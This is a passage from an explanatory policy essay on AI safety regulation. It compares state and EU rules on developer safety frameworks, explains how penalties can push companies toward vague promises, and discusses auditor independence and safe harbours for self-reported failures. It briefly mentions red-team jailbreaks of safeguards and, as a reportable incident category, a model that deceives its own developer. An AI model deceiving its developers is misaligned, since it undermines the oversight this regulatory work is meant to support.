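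| California and New York | Developer, on listed topics | No audit required | No audit required |
| Illinois | Developer, on listed topics | Developer | No routine recheck |
| EU code | Developer, with more required content | Developer | No routine recheck |

### Why strict penalties can lead to modest promises

A law that holds a company to its own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Imagine that the hypothetical defender is deciding what to write about explosives. It could say that it will take "appropriate measures", which it can hardly fail to do. It could promise that its safeguards will withstand a red team for five hours, which it expects to miss 20% of the time, or for ten hours, which it expects to miss 50% of the time. Customers and regulators value the more specific promises, and the defender puts that goodwill at $1 million for five hours and $2 million for ten.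 The expected gain from each promise then depends on the penalty for missing it:

| Promise | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $4 million | Penalty of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate measures" | $0 | $0 | **$0** |
| Five hours | $0.8 million | **$0.2 million** | −$1 million |
| Ten hours | **$1.5 million** | $0 | −$3 million |

With the same safeguards in every case, the defender makes its boldest promise when the penalty is low and its vaguest when the penalty is high.

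Both California and New York reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million in a late change to the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lower penalties may encourage bolder promises, but they also make it cheaper to break them. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest these rules cover, takes in more than $1 million a day. Bad publicity from breaking a promise would probably cost it more than the fine.

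California also exempts false statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that honestly overestimates its safeguards, but not one that fails to follow its framework. A company could therefore be penalized for sincerely promising ten hours and falling short, but not if it had promised nothing specific. Courts can consider the severity of the violation, which might reduce the penalty.

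California's law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether developers are writing vaguer frameworks in response. There are three main ways to reduce the incentive to do so.

**Minimum content.** A legislature or regulator can decide what every developer has to promise. Suppose the law required the ten-hour promise, and the defender could spend $1.2 million on its explosives safeguards to cut its chance of breaking that promise from 50% to 20%. With a $10 million penalty, the defender would make the improvement because it would save $3 million in penalties on average. With a $1 million penalty, it would save only $300,000, so it wouldn't make the improvement. A penalty heavy enough to discourage voluntary promises can therefore improve safety when developers can't choose what to promise.

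The state laws only partly constrain scope, because a developer must address each listed topic but can do so weakly. The EU code's named risks and external evaluators are closer to a real minimum. Templates may also help. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a complete framework might look like, drawing mainly on the EU code and also on California's law. A regulator could ask a developer why its own framework omits something in the example.

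**Public comparison.** All three states require developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can see which developers promise less. The Future of Life Institute compares the outside testing of eight developers, three of them from China. Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make such comparisons easier. A developer with a vague framework then loses some goodwill, much as it would for a missing test result. But as the transparency index showed, a large company may be content with a middling rank. Comparison also puts little pressure on developers if they all make the same modest promise.

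An outside body can write the standard and apply it to everyone, as the US now does with protection profiles. Companies then no longer write the text, so they can't gain by keeping it vague. But they can again build for a known test, and a published list of attacks would go out of date quickly. A standard for AI safeguards would probably work better if it fixed the areas to test, the attacker's resources and the pass mark but let the red team choose its attacks.

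### What an auditor could examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* would give auditors more freedom than any of these laws do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only checking those the company chose. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation. A test of one released model, for example, wouldn't reveal how the company uses more powerful models internally or whether managers overrule its safety staff.

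Their four levels of assurance would show readers how much an audit relied on the company's word. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the few at the frontier. At the second level, auditors would see more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. Unlike the levels in Common Criteria, these rise with the breadth of the audit as well as its depth, so a company couldn't easily get a high level for a narrow claim. Illinois doesn't specify a level, so readers of an audit there will have to work out from its description of the methods whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

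Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and Gujarat's central fund is one candidate with experimental evidence behind it. They also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, so that a company can't keep citing an audit of safeguards it has since changed. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess or insure AI systems and might gain business from such a scheme.

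The Frontier Model Forum describes a more limited role for outside assessments, which complement internal ones and go only as deep as the developer decides. The Forum presents this as its members' current and emerging practice, not as a standard, and its report doesn't cover audits of regulatory compliance.

Some of the Forum's advice would still be useful in a stricter system. It says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Checking results close to the threshold would have worked well in Gujarat, where false readings clustered just below the limit. An auditor could recheck all of these and a random sample of the rest, so that a developer couldn't escape checks by reporting a slightly better figure. The Forum also warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger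 as evidence of safety, a mistake that a developer could easily make if it never tested explosives.

The two accounts differ most over who decides what the audit leaves out. In the Forum's version, a developer that wanted to hide weak explosives safeguards could ask assessors to review its biology tests, and they might do that job well without examining explosives at all. An auditor that can adjust the scope as problems emerge could ask about explosives from the start. This freedom might lead to wasteful or intrusive requests, so Brundage and colleagues combine it with a standard process and a chance for the company to correct factual errors.

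### Lighter penalties for reporting one's own failures

An auditor will always know less about a developer's safeguards than the developer does. Regulators can try to get developers to share what they know by offering a safe harbour, which protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours for good-faith researchers and auditors, who might otherwise face legal trouble for attacking a model. A safe harbour could also protect developers that find and report their own failures.

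The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can reduce fines for companies that report their own violations without weakening deterrence. Suppose a regulator detects 20% of violations and fines each one $10 million, so that a violation costs a company $2 million on average. If the regulator offers to fine companies that report themselves slightly less than $2 million, those that have broken the rule will report it, and breaking the rule will still cost them about as much as before. The regulator no longer has to spend money on catching them. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay about $2 million for certain instead of facing a 20% chance of paying $10 million.

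If the discount eliminated the fine for reported violations, a company could neglect its safeguards, report the failure and carry on. But companies would do better by staying silent if the discount still left them with a $3 million fine for a violation they reported.

This argument assumes that the company knows about its violation. A developer often has to pay for tests to find out whether a safeguard is weak, so the discount for reporting has to be larger. The hypothetical defender puts the chance of a hole in its explosives safeguards at 0.70. If it doesn't test, and the regulator treats unknown holes like hidden ones, it expects to pay 0.70 × $2 million = $1.4 million. If it runs a $350,000 test and reports any hole for just under $2 million, it expects to pay almost $1.75 million, so it prefers not to test. To make the test worthwhile, the regulator has to either cut the fine for a reported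 hole to below $1.5 million or keep it at $2 million and raise the fine for an unreported hole above $12.5 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered discounts of this kind since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way, the agency cuts that part by 75%, so companies have an incentive to check systematically. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

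In a 2011 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that after companies used this policy, regulators inspected them less, and the companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. The lighter oversight therefore seems to have been justified. But the companies had volunteered, so some may have been on course to improve anyway.

Short and Toffel (2010) studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act and found that a promise to self-police didn't always lead to better behaviour. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

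For AI, this suggests that a safe harbour would work best alongside independent checks that California and New York don't yet require. Without those checks, it might mainly attract developers that were already careful, because the developers that worry evaluators most would have little to fear from staying silent.

Current state laws also don't require the reports that might help most. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which nearly always means someone has already been harmed. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a developer's red team finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody has used yet, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report. California's and New York's laws also don't reduce penalties for developers that come forward, so a developer that discovers it has broken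 its own framework has little legal reason to tell anyone.
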